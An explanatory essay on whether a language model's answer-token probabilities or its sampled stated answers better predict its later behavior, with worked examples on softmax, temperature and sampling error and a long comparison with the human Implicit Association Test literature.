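# Do a language model's answer probabilities or its stated answers better predict what it does?

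## What is being compared: answer probabilities, stated answers and actions

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models for advice, for decisions and increasingly to carry out whole jobs on a computer, so they would like to know in advance what a given model will tend to do, such as which charity it will recommend to a donor or which requests it will refuse. Because nobody can test every situation, researchers ask the model short questions and treat its replies as evidence of a preference, which here means only a tendency to favor one option over another.

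Researchers can use two kinds of evidence to predict what a model will do. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and researchers can look up how much probability falls on each answer. This is the answer probability. They can also let the model write and record its stated answer. Anyone who tests models has a practical interest in which of the two better predicts what the model later does. Psychologists have had a similar dispute over attitudes that people report on questionnaires and attitudes that researchers infer from, for instance, how quickly people respond. Their ways of judging a measure are useful here too.

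In the simplest case, a language model produces its stated answer by drawing at random from its answer probabilities, so those probabilities don't reveal a separate view behind the answer. The two measures differ only under certain conditions.

### How probabilities become words

A model processes text in pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is split into several. An example in Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, keeps "undoubtedly" whole and splits "bestest". A capital letter is normally one token, which is why so many tests use lettered options.

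Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, then dividing each result by their total, which makes the values add up to one (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

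pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a question has options A, B and C with logits 2, 1 and 0, and assume for simplicity that every other token has zero probability. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The model still has to choose one token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model answers A every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the model answers A about two times in three. With either method, the model adds the chosen token to the text, computes new logits for the longer text, and repeats the process.

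Most systems also have a setting called temperature, written T, which divides every logit before softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature stretches the differences between logits and a high one shrinks them. For the same three options (rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than one):

| Decoding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
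| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The options rank in the same order in every row, but temperature changes how often the runner-up appears. Lowering it can destroy information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against doing so just to get steadier results. In Miller's example, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero, each probability rounds up to 1 or down to 0, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With preferences, the same rounding produces identical records for a model split 51 to 49 and a model split 99 to 1.

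### When the two measures coincide

Suppose the answer is a single token, the model writes nothing before it, and the token is sampled at temperature 1 from the full set of probabilities. Each stated answer is then a random draw from the answer probabilities, so over many draws the share of answers that are "A" approaches the probability of "A".

Any remaining difference is sampling error. Its typical size for n draws is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.105 when p = 0.67 and n = 20. Twenty draws will contain about thirteen As on average, but any number from nine to seventeen is unsurprising, and in about 15 percent of such batches option C will not appear. A count of eleven As, a share of 0.55, is therefore consistent with an answer probability of 0.67. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes about 2,000 draws.

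Miller uses this equivalence to advise people who test models. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected score on a question is the probability of the correct token, so a tester who can read that probability has no reason to sample answers. Reading it removes the random part of the variance, which asking each question K times would only divide by K. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses the same method for preferences. It labels two moral vignettes "1" and "2", sets the temperature to 1, and reads the choice probability for each pair, in each order, directly from the first token. With human subjects, researchers have to estimate such a probability from how often people choose each option over repeated trials.

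*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated the next-token probabilities of the open model OLMo-7B by sampling alone, and the correlation with the real ones rose from 0.71 with one sample per prompt to 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o mini score 96,800 journal articles on a four-point scale, five times each. The probabilities of the score tokens closely but not exactly matched the scores that the model gave the same article in other runs. One likely reason for the difference is that a hosted model's probabilities can vary between runs. In five runs of one identical prompt, the probability of a score of 3 was 82 percent twice, 92 percent twice and 90 percent once.

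If an experiment meets the conditions above and answer probabilities predict later behavior better than a handful of stated answers, the likely explanation is that so few answers give a noisy estimate, and more samples would remove the difference. The result would not be evidence that the model has a preference that appears in its probabilities but not in its stated answers.

### What opens a real gap

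For the two measures to differ by more than noise, something has to differ in how the researcher obtained them.

Answer probabilities and stated answers often come from different prompts. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compare the probabilities of option letters with a verbalized distribution, a list of percentages over the options that the model writes out as text. They instruct the model to simulate one respondent's answer in a single character for the letters, and to express how a whole group would answer for the percentages. These are separate questions, and no step in the computation ties the percentages a model writes to the probabilities from which it would draw a letter. It is therefore not very surprising that the two methods gave different most likely options on 37 percent of the survey questions.

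Text before the answer can also make answer probabilities misleading, and this is easy to miss. In one reply from Thelwall and Yang's study, the model wrote "Score: 3*", so the digit was the fourth token, after "Score", a colon and a space. The probability of "3" was about 0.0006 at the first position, where "Score" had about 0.77, and 0.997 at the fourth. Anyone who checked only the first position would wrongly conclude that the model was very unlikely to give a 3.

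Reasoning is the long version of the same problem. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the overall chance of ending on A is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(A | r)

where r stands for one possible reasoning text. Imagine that half the chains come down in favor of A and half in favor of B, and that after reaching a conclusion the model writes the matching letter with probability 0.98. A probability read after a single chain will be 0.98 or 0.02. Fresh runs will nonetheless end on A half the time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) relies mainly on sampled outputs for this reason, and switches the reasoning off when it does inspect logits. Reading the first token before any reasoning does not help either, since, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out, that number is not the probability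 of the answer line with which the reasoning eventually ends. To recover the overall figure a researcher has to run many chains and average, which is sampling again.

Altered decoding changes the probabilities a model samples from, so the model gives an answer more or less often than its original answer probability implies. In the worked example, the answer probability for A is 0.67 at temperature 1, but the model gives A 87 percent of the time when sampled at temperature 0.5. Some systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling, which has a similar effect.

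The remaining source is a question about the model itself. A researcher can ask "How much do you like this charity?" instead of "Which charity should I give to?", so that the model describes its own leanings rather than making a choice. It may describe them inaccurately. The reply to such a question also has answer probabilities, because a researcher can ask for a rating from 1 to 9 and read the probability of each digit. An experiment that compares letter probabilities from a choice with written self-ratings therefore changes both the question and the way of reading the answer. If one of them predicts behavior better, it will not be obvious which change is responsible.

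### Four ways of taking a reading

Under the labels "probabilities" and "stated preferences", published studies use at least four different readouts.

The most common measure of answer probability is the option-token probability, the probability of "A" or "B" as the next token. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* defines a raw form, which is the token's probability among all tokens, and a normalized form, which divides the raw probability by the total for the valid options. The choice between them can matter a lot. If A has 0.30, B has 0.10 and words like "I" that tend to open a refusal have the other 0.60, the normalized probability of A is 0.75. That figure leaves out the most likely outcome, that the model would decline to choose.

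Commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and some return none. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the top 20. If a valid option is missing from that list, it assigns the option an equal share of the remaining probability, capped at the smallest probability among the listed options. *MORABLES* (2025) compared generated answers with log-probabilities, which were available for GPT-4o but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models tested. When a service returns no probabilities, stated answers are the only measure available.

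Where the options are phrases and not letters, a researcher can compute the likelihood of each whole candidate text. Ding (2026), in *JET*, a system for choosing among fixed answers, multiplies the probabilities of the candidate's tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

L(c) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of candidate c. Dividing each likelihood by the total over all candidates gives a distribution. For example, likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25. Each candidate's share depends on its wording and length, and on which other candidates are included, so adding a third phrase, even a paraphrase of one already there, changes every share.

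Length is the most troublesome of these, because each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) corrects for this by averaging the log-probability per token, which can reverse a preference. A two-token answer with probability 0.5 at each token has a likelihood of 0.25, and a four-token answer with 0.6 at each token has 0.13, so the product favors the short answer while the average favors the long one. Both rules are valid, so the meaning of "the model's answer probability" for a phrase depends on which one the researcher uses. Scoring every answer can also take a lot of computation. For a choice among 300 airports, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) puts it at 300 to 900 passes through the network for one distribution.

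The simplest kind of stated answer is a sampled choice, which a researcher collects by asking the model a question, recording the option it picks and asking again. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured preferences over 72 entities this way in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They put all 2,556 pairs to each model five times at temperature 1, balanced the order in which the two names appeared, and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a variant that needs only one reply, in which the model writes 30 draws as a string of digits. Those draws are not independent, because each digit is generated conditional on the earlier ones, so the convergence argument does not apply to them.

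The last group consists of self-reports and verbalized distributions. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses self-reports, asking models to rate how much they would enjoy an activity from 0 to 100. A verbalized distribution asks the model to give percentages for all the options at once. Both are easy to collect and work with any model that can write, but they are the readouts least directly tied to the sampling step. In the airport study, Llama-3.3-70B nearly always named the same destination when it had to pick one, but spread its percentages broadly across destinations when asked for a distribution.

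### From the question to the action

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and its predictive validity, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistent the measure's results are on repetition or with equivalent items. Predictive validity is how well the measure predicts separately observed behavior. Reading a model's answer probability directly instead of drawing twenty samples improves reliability because it removes sampling noise. Whether it also improves predictive validity has to be tested, and the answer probably depends on the behavior being predicted.

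Another way to sort the behaviors comes from psychology, where a question and a behavior correspond when they match in target, action, context and time. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a card game that measures risk-taking. A statement about intending to flip cards carefully corresponds closely to play, unlike a statement about being a cautious person. The paper reports that in humans, intentions aimed at a specific behavior correlate with it at about 0.47, while broad personality traits rarely get above 0.20. Experiments on language models vary at least as much as these examples in how closely the question corresponds to the downstream action, which is what the model does in a separate task.

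In the closest comparisons, the action is another choice of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a single ranking to each model's choices in each of four domains, and used it to predict choices held back from the fitting. The rankings predicted these correctly 94.4 percent of the time on average and never less than 88.9 percent. The models' choices were impressively consistent, but since the held-back items were more questions of the same kind, the result is much closer to a test of reliability than to a prediction of how a model will act.

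A choice in a scenario is a step closer to action than a general statement of values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with the options they pick in moral dilemmas set in specific situations. The model still picks from a short list, so a researcher can measure its answer probability as easily as before, but the details of the situation now also affect its choice.

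In some experiments, models have to do the tasks they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required this of 20 models instead of only asking them to rank the tasks. *Social Priors* (2026) has a model write A or B on the first line and then complete the task it picked, and measures its preference by the probabilities of those two letters. The answer probability in this design is already part of the action, because the letter determines which task the model then does.

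Advice is written as free text rather than chosen from a short list of answers. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first establishes a model's own position on questions such as whether governments should cancel student debt. Then, in a fresh conversation, a user who faces a decision and already leans one way asks for advice. The paper measures how far the response moves with the user's lean and how far it moves with the model's own position. No single token gives the recommendation, so someone has to read the text and judge what it recommends. Errors in that judgment will lower the correlation with any measure of preference, whether the measure comes from answer probabilities or stated answers.

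Refusal is even less like an answer to a forced choice between A and B, because that format has no option to refuse. Slama and colleagues measured refusal by asking for donation advice and counting how many attempts, up to 100, it took to get a usable answer. Their preference questions measured which of two entities a model preferred, while the refusal count measured whether it would engage with them at all.

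Multi-step tasks are the furthest removed from a direct question. In one task, *Value Leakage* has a model try to send money to a recipient and counts its attempts, stopping after 300 turns. By then thousands of tokens separate the action from the original question, and the outcome depends on the model's skill as well as its preferences. Skill is a milder problem when Slama and colleagues tell a model that correct answers on a reading test will earn money for a named entity. A preference can show up there only as a difference in accuracy, which is hard to detect if the model already gets most of the questions right.

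All of these comparisons can also differ in whether the model's earlier answer is in the prompt when it acts. Kocielnik and colleagues run the questionnaire and the task both in a shared conversation and in separate ones. In a shared conversation, the prompt for the action includes the stated answer, so a match between the two may mean only that the model continued the text consistently. Slama and colleagues put their preference questions and tasks in separate queries, which rules out that explanation.

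## What implicit tests measure and how well they predicted human behavior

People's stated attitudes predict their behavior only modestly, and psychologists have tried for decades to find a better predictor. A questionnaire measures an attitude directly by asking about it, while an indirect measure infers the attitude from how someone performs on another task. The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. Researchers who study language models have borrowed the test's vocabulary, and some also hope that bypassing stated answers will predict behavior better, but the evidence from people gives little support for this.

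### From sorting speed to a score

The IAT is a timed sorting task. In a version about age, a participant sits at a computer and sorts faces and words with two keys, as quickly as possible:

1. Faces only: left key for young, right key for elderly.
2. Words only: left for good words, right for bad ones.
3. Faces and words mixed: left for young faces and good words, right for elderly faces and bad words.
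4. Faces only, with the sides swapped: left for elderly, right for young.
5. Faces and words mixed again: left for elderly faces and good words, right for young faces and bad words.

The data come from steps 3 and 5. The idea is that people sort two things with the same key more easily if they already associate them, so someone who associates youth with good things should sort faster in step 3 than in step 5. Because practice also makes people faster, half of the participants usually do the two pairings in the opposite order.

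The usual score, called D, divides the difference in average speed by the standard deviation of all the response times:

D = (mean time in step 5 − mean time in step 3) / standard deviation of all times in both steps

Suppose a participant's times are 500, 600, 800 and 900 milliseconds in step 3, and 550, 750, 850 and 1,050 in step 5. The means are 700 and 800, the standard deviation of all eight times is 189, and D is 100/189, or 0.53. A second participant who takes exactly twice as long over everything has a difference of 200 and a standard deviation of 378, and so gets the same D. Without the division, slow people would look more biased just for being slow. (Real tests have many more trials, and the standard scoring splits each mixed step into a short and a long round and averages their two D scores.)

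A D of 0.53 means that this person sorts faster when "young" shares a key with "good". The IAT score can't separate liking the young from disliking the elderly, because every trial contrasts the two. A language model's choice between two charities also shows only a relative preference.

### Why psychologists wanted it

People may hide attitudes that they expect others to condemn, and they may have attitudes they can't report because they are unaware of them. A timed task offers a way around both problems, since few people can deliberately respond a tenth of a second slower on some trials than on others. Psychologists already had evidence that speed reveals associations. Experiments in the 1970s had found that people recognize the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread" (recounted in Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and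 Intergroup Behavior*).

The average attitudes toward minorities that people reported on questionnaires had moved close to neutral, but large inequalities between groups remained. Unreported bias seemed a plausible part of the explanation.

If this reasoning is right, the IAT should predict behavior better than self-report on sensitive subjects, where people have a reason to hide what they think. It should also be best at predicting behavior that people don't deliberately control, such as how far they sit from someone. Researchers have tested both predictions many times.

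### The dispute over prediction

Early results looked strong. In a much-cited 2001 experiment by McConnell and Leibold, race IAT scores had a correlation of 0.39 with behavior, according to the psychology blog Replication Index. The scores therefore accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in behavior (0.39 squared).

*Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* (2009) reanalyzed data from the 2001 experiment and from a 2005 study by Ziegert and Hanges. Adding IAT scores to the statistical models reduced prediction error very little, and the scores did not predict what a given individual would do. The results also changed depending on how the analysis handled outliers, which statistical model it used, and how it allowed for disagreement between the raters who had judged the behavior. Participants in the 2001 experiment appeared on the whole to have favored Black people, although the original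 paper had suggested the reverse.

A positive correlation is compatible with that, because it only compares participants with each other. If everyone is friendlier to a Black person than to a White one, but the difference is smaller among people with high IAT scores, the scores still correlate with "bias". Similarly, a measure may correctly rank language models by how much they favor one side and still mislead a researcher about which side most of them favor.

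Also in 2009, Greenwald and three colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 122 studies on subjects from drug use to consumer products. The IAT's average correlation with behavior between Black and White people was 0.24, compared with about 0.12 for self-report. For behavior toward other social groups, the figures were 0.20 and about 0.12. These results seemed to fit the theory's prediction that the IAT would have an advantage on sensitive subjects. Self-report predicted behavior better in the other seven areas, which included politics, consumer choice and close relationships, often by a wide margin.

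Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, went back to the area where the IAT had done best. They gathered 46 reports with 86 separate samples and found average correlations of 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for self-report. They gave several reasons for the lower IAT figure. The earlier analysis had averaged different outcomes from the same sample into one number, had left out some eligible results, and had included one that came from fabricated data. Newer studies had also tended to find weaker correlations. Breaking the results down by type of behavior gives this picture:

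| What researchers tried to predict | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with another person, such as choosing a partner for a task | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Judgments of other people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Views on policies and candidates | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Subtle behavior, such as posture and displays of emotion | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Response times on other tasks | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Brain activity | 0.42 | 0.34 |

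The row for subtle behavior is the most damaging to the theory, because the IAT should have predicted that behavior best. The 95 percent confidence interval for its correlation runs from −0.03 to 0.18, so the correlation may be zero. The highest figures are for brain activity, which Oswald and colleagues reasonably decline to count as discrimination. They also point out that published brain-imaging studies leave out null results. The self-report figure for brain activity comes from only 25 people.

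Self-report was at a disadvantage in these studies. Its correlation with behavior was 0.12, against 0.14 for the IAT, but earlier meta-analyses of explicit prejudice measures had found correlations of 0.24 and 0.26. Oswald and colleagues found little sign that researchers had matched their questions to the behavior. Some studies of mock verdicts, for example, asked participants about their general feelings toward a group or about its economic position, when a question about its members' moral character would have been more relevant to the decision. So the IAT did about as well as rather poorly chosen questions. A language model's stated answers could likewise predict its behavior less well than its answer probabilities do if the researcher asks a vague question to get the stated answers and a specific one to get the probabilities.

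Researchers on both sides had a stake in the results. Greenwald and Banaji, who helped create the IAT, co-wrote the 2009 analysis and later Kurdi's. Three of the five people who wrote the 2013 analysis consulted for a company that provides services on legal uses of this kind of research.

### Can small correlations matter?

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that statistically small effects can have large consequences for society, because they affect many people or the same people repeatedly. Oswald's team answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that all the meta-analyses, whatever their methods, found that IAT scores were not good predictors of discrimination.

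Kurdi and colleagues later illustrated the argument with the 5.7 million job openings in the United States in March 2017. They calculated that if an equally qualified man and woman applied for each job, a correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring would result in men getting 3.36 million of the jobs and women getting 2.34 million.

The principle is right, but I doubt that the calculation follows.

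Small biases in hiring add up only if the average decision favors one sex. A correlation between managers' IAT scores and their decisions doesn't show whether it does, because it measures only how managers with high and low scores differ from each other. Suppose each manager chooses between a man and a woman. Half of the managers have high scores and choose the man 55 percent of the time, while the other half have low scores and choose him 45 percent of the time. The correlation is 0.10, but men and women get equal numbers of jobs.

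For a language model, a researcher can measure that average lean directly. If one model gives a million people advice about two charities and recommends the first 51 percent of the time, that charity gets 20,000 more recommendations than the other. A lean too small to notice in any one conversation can have a large total effect, and detecting it requires precision more than a high correlation. How small a lean must be before it stops mattering remains unsettled, and Replication Index criticizes the IAT's defenders for never setting a threshold.

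The 2015 reply also conceded that the test's measurement problems make it unsuitable for identifying individuals who are likely to discriminate, but the test's defenders were not consistent about this. Journalist Jesse Singal's article *Psychology’s favourite tool for measuring implicit bias is still mired in controversy* (British Psychological Society, 2018) quotes a 2017 email in which Greenwald wrote that the IAT could be used to select people less likely to discriminate. The following year he co-authored Kurdi's paper, which said its authors had always advised against selecting people with a single IAT.

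### Better studies, and attempts to change the score

Kurdi and colleagues analyzed 217 reports with 36,071 participants, far more data than anyone before them. The average correlation between IAT scores and behavior toward social groups fell again, to 0.10, so IAT scores explained 1 percent of the variation in behavior. The researchers expect 90 percent of true correlations to lie between −0.14 and 0.32. Few individual studies were large enough to distinguish between correlations in this range. The median sample had 40 people, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least 0.43.

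The authors then selected studies by design. The strictest group had the link between IAT and behavior as its main subject, used a standard IAT or one close variant, contrasted true opposites such as "good" and "bad", measured behavior toward one group relative to another, and matched the test closely to the behavior. They relaxed these conditions step by step:

| Studies included | Average correlation | People needed to detect it |
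|---|---|---|
| All five conditions met (13 studies) | 0.37 | 54 |
| Any pair of attributes, any scoring of behavior | 0.23 | 145 |
| Also any version of the test and any degree of match | 0.13 | 461 |
| All studies | 0.10 | 782 |

Six studies that did badly on all these conditions averaged 0.02.

The 0.37 figure is probably too optimistic. It rests on 13 studies, and its confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.54. Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have made the link to behavior their main subject after seeing that it was strong. A closer match between test and behavior predicted higher IAT correlations only when the coders who rated the match knew the results. A blind coder's ratings did not significantly predict them. For self-report, the blind coder's ratings did predict higher correlations, so the evidence for matching question to behavior is stronger for direct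 measures.

An IAT compares two groups, so it should predict the difference between donations to a Black and a White student group better than it predicts donations to either alone. Studies of language models can use the same approach without extra work, by testing whether a model's preference between two charities predicts how often it recommends one over the other.

As the theory predicted, self-report was better at predicting behavior that people could more easily control, with the expected correlation rising from 0.01 for the least controllable behavior to 0.16 for the most. Contrary to the theory, the IAT predicted both kinds about equally well. Results differ for sequential priming, another indirect measure, which times responses to a word or picture that follows a brief cue. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski's *Understanding Implicit Bias* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 167 sequential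 priming studies, which found an average correlation of 0.28. The correlation rose to 0.4 where dual-process theories predicted a strong link and fell to about zero where they predicted none. These theories hold that automatic and deliberate processes both produce behavior and can lead to different actions.

Brownstein and colleagues also ask what counts as good prediction. They give a correlation of 0.24 between scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and first-year grades, and of 0.2 to 0.3 between IQ and income. These figures suggest that 0.8 is too high a standard, but the IAT's latest average correlation is less than half of either.

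Something can predict behavior well without causing it. Forscher, Lai and colleagues examined this in a 2019 meta-analysis of attempts to change people's scores on implicit measures. Brownstein and colleagues' summary is that changes in the scores may not go along with changes in behavior. The British Psychological Society article quotes a preprint, probably an earlier version of the same paper, which concludes that implicit bias can be changed but that changing it does not necessarily change explicit bias or behavior. Similarly, a developer who trains a language model until its answer probabilities look balanced may find that its advice has not changed.

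### What one measure adds to another

Two measures can predict behavior equally well and still be worth using together. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that a measure brings when another is already in use. Researchers usually express it as a difference between two shares of explained variation:

incremental validity of the IAT = R²(self-report and IAT) − R²(self-report alone)

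In Oswald and colleagues' data on race, the average correlation with behavior was 0.15 for the IAT and 0.10 for self-report, and the two measures correlated with each other at 0.14. Given these correlations, self-report alone explains 1.0 percent of the variation in behavior and both measures together explain 2.9 percent, so the IAT adds 1.9 percentage points. The IAT alone explains 2.3 percent, so self-report adds 0.6 points. Across their analyses, either measure added 0.1 to 2.0 points for race and 0.2 to 5.4 points for ethnicity.

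Random error can produce figures like these even when both measures reflect the same attitude, so the figures don't establish that each measure captures something the other misses. Suppose two measures of the same attitude contain enough random error that they correlate at only 0.5, and each correlates with behavior at 0.3. Either alone explains 9 percent of the variation in behavior, and the two together explain 12 percent. The second measure adds 3 percentage points because combining two noisy measures reduces the effect of the error in each.

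Kurdi and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for the error in each measure. With self-report held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in IAT score was associated with 0.14 standard deviations more biased behavior. The corresponding figure for self-report was 0.11. Both were clearly above zero, which is the best evidence that the IAT predicts some behavior that self-report does not. The evidence is tentative because only 20 percent of the IATs and 33 percent of the self-reports came with the reliability figures that the method requires, and the researchers had to simulate the rest.

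Noise can inflate incremental validity (how much one measure improves on another's predictions) for language models too. Adding an answer probability to five sampled answers will very likely improve the prediction just because the probability is less noisy, so a fair test needs many more sampled answers.

### The question and the readout are separate choices

People who compare answer probabilities with the IAT often run together two decisions. One is whether to ask about the preference directly or to infer it from another task. The other is whether to read probabilities or written text. Any combination is possible:

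| | Read the probabilities | Read the written text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Ask "Which charity do you prefer, A or B?" and look up the probability of "A" | Ask the same question and record the letter |
| Indirect task | Compare the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" as the first word of "___ is a nurse" | Give the model a list of words and have it write "Julia" or "Ben" after each |

Both indirect examples resemble ones in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025). Bai and colleagues' word-association test uses the word-list approach. It is an indirect measure, even though the model writes out every answer, because nobody asks the model what it thinks of men and women. Reading logits after a question about charities is still a direct measure. If the question's wording pushes the model toward a diplomatic answer, it does so by changing the same probabilities the researcher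 reads.

Research on people has mostly varied the type of question and the type of response measured at the same time. A questionnaire uses direct questions and records answers in words, while the Implicit Association Test (IAT) is indirect and measures how fast people respond.

An exception is a 1986 study, described by Brownstein and colleagues, in which Fazio and Williams asked people directly about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, then presidential candidates, and timed their answers. Attitudes accounted for 80 percent of the variation in voting among people who answered quickly and 44 percent among those who answered slowly. The stated answer gave the attitude, and its speed helped show how firm the attitude was. This seems a better human parallel than the IAT for reading logits after a direct question. A model that gives charity A a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.55 will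 usually both write "A", but the difference in probability may indicate how likely each is to stick to that answer in other situations.

Lin and Li also treat models' generated text and decisions as ways to detect implicit bias. In one example, a pair of reference letters describes "Kelly" as a pleasure to work with and "Joseph" as a natural leader. Comparing letters is a reasonable way to find bias, but writing them is also the kind of behavior that a measure of bias is supposed to predict. If a researcher measures a preference from some letters and uses it to predict others, a correct prediction mainly shows that the model is consistent.

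### Where the analogy breaks down

Logits differ from the reaction times measured in an Implicit Association Test (IAT). IAT participants nearly always press the correct key, and the information lies in how long they take. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether it puts 0.99 on one option or splits evenly between two, and it draws its answer from those probabilities. The closest human equivalent would be how often a person would pick A if they could answer the same question many times without remembering that they had answered it before.

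The Implicit Association Test relies on people having more control over their words than over their response speed. A language model has no comparable separate channel that is unaffected by training, because the same weights produce its answer probabilities and, through them, its words. Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, changes those weights. Developers train a model to stop expressing a preference by lowering the probability that it will express one.

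A preference that a model no longer states may still show in the probabilities of answers it rarely gives. Suppose a trained model declines to choose between two charities 99 percent of the time, with 0.8 percent on charity A and 0.2 percent on charity B. Twenty samples would most likely all be refusals, but the logits would show a ratio of four to one in favor of A. The ratio might be a trace of an earlier preference that still affects the model's advice, or it might be an accident of wording among answers that the model almost never gives. Telling these apart requires testing whether the ratio predicts the model's behavior.

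Indirect tasks can reveal bias that direct questions miss. According to Lin and Li, a model may reject the question "Are men better at leadership?" and still favor male candidates for leadership positions. Training on direct questions may not carry over to tasks that look very different. But this difference comes from what the model is asked, so it would appear in the written text as well as in the probabilities.

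In human meta-analyses on race and ethnicity, Oswald and colleagues found that implicit and explicit bias predicted behavior about equally well, and Kurdi and colleagues found that the two made unique contributions of similar size. These findings don't support Lin and Li's statement that implicit bias influences behavior more strongly than explicit bias does.

The correlations aren't comparable either. In the human studies each data point is a person, and a study needs 782 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. A study of language models might include only 20 models, and the correlation would then have to be about 0.59 for the same chance of detection. Models from one developer also tend to resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample size. Researchers can get around this by testing many pairs of options within a single model, but they are then predicting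 which options that model will favor, whereas the IAT studies tried to predict which people would discriminate more than others.

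## When answer probabilities and stated answers disagree

Sometimes a model's answer probabilities favor one option and its stated answer names another. Most documented disagreements have more ordinary causes than an unstated preference. Often the researcher read the probabilities at a point where the model was not yet answering, or used different questions to get the probabilities and the stated answer.

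### When the first token is not an answer

The first token of a reply is often not the answer, as with "Score: 3*". An assistant asked for its view on gun control may well begin with "Sure", or with "I" as in "I can't take a position on that". Even then, one of the option letters will have a higher first-token probability than the others.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable answer letter differs from the option given in its written reply. They put 414 opinion questions from American surveys to six assistant models, shuffling the options ten times per question, and trained a classifier to identify the option given in each reply. The classifier agreed with human labels 99 percent of the time. The letter and the reply differed in 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals accounted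 for a good part of the mismatch but not all of it. Instructing the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six but did not eliminate it.

MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, has correct answers, so the same comparison there can show which reading is more accurate. The smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0 percent right in its written replies and 34.9 percent by its first-token probabilities. Here the probabilities reflected less of the model's knowledge than its written replies did.

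Those models are old now, and the larger ones did better, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a new version of the problem in Qwen3-4B, which they report in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt shows the model a reading-comprehension question that ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Qwen3-4B answers the reading question first and gives its forecast afterwards. In 118 of 120 cases its most probable first token was a letter, and the five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

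Normalizing hides the problem, because probabilities of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ become an ordinary-looking 0.75 and 0.25. In this experiment, the resulting forecasts were no better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.50. Their AUC, the chance that a question the reader got right has a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, averaged 0.49 over three Qwen3 models. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. They suggest adding up the options' raw probabilities before normalizing and being suspicious of the forecasts if the total is usually below one half.

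Answer probabilities can still be useful when their total is low. Guo and colleagues also tested a software library that asks a model whether its own answer is true or false and then reads the probability of "True". The Qwen3 models nearly always began with a letter instead, and on MMLU questions "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of "True" alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, but dividing it by the total for "True" and "False" gave an AUC of 0.66, and 0.86 on a set of trivia questions.

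So the relative probabilities of words that a model will almost never write can be informative. The model that nearly always declines to choose between two charities still gives one four times the probability of the other, and it is worth testing whether that ratio predicts what the model does.

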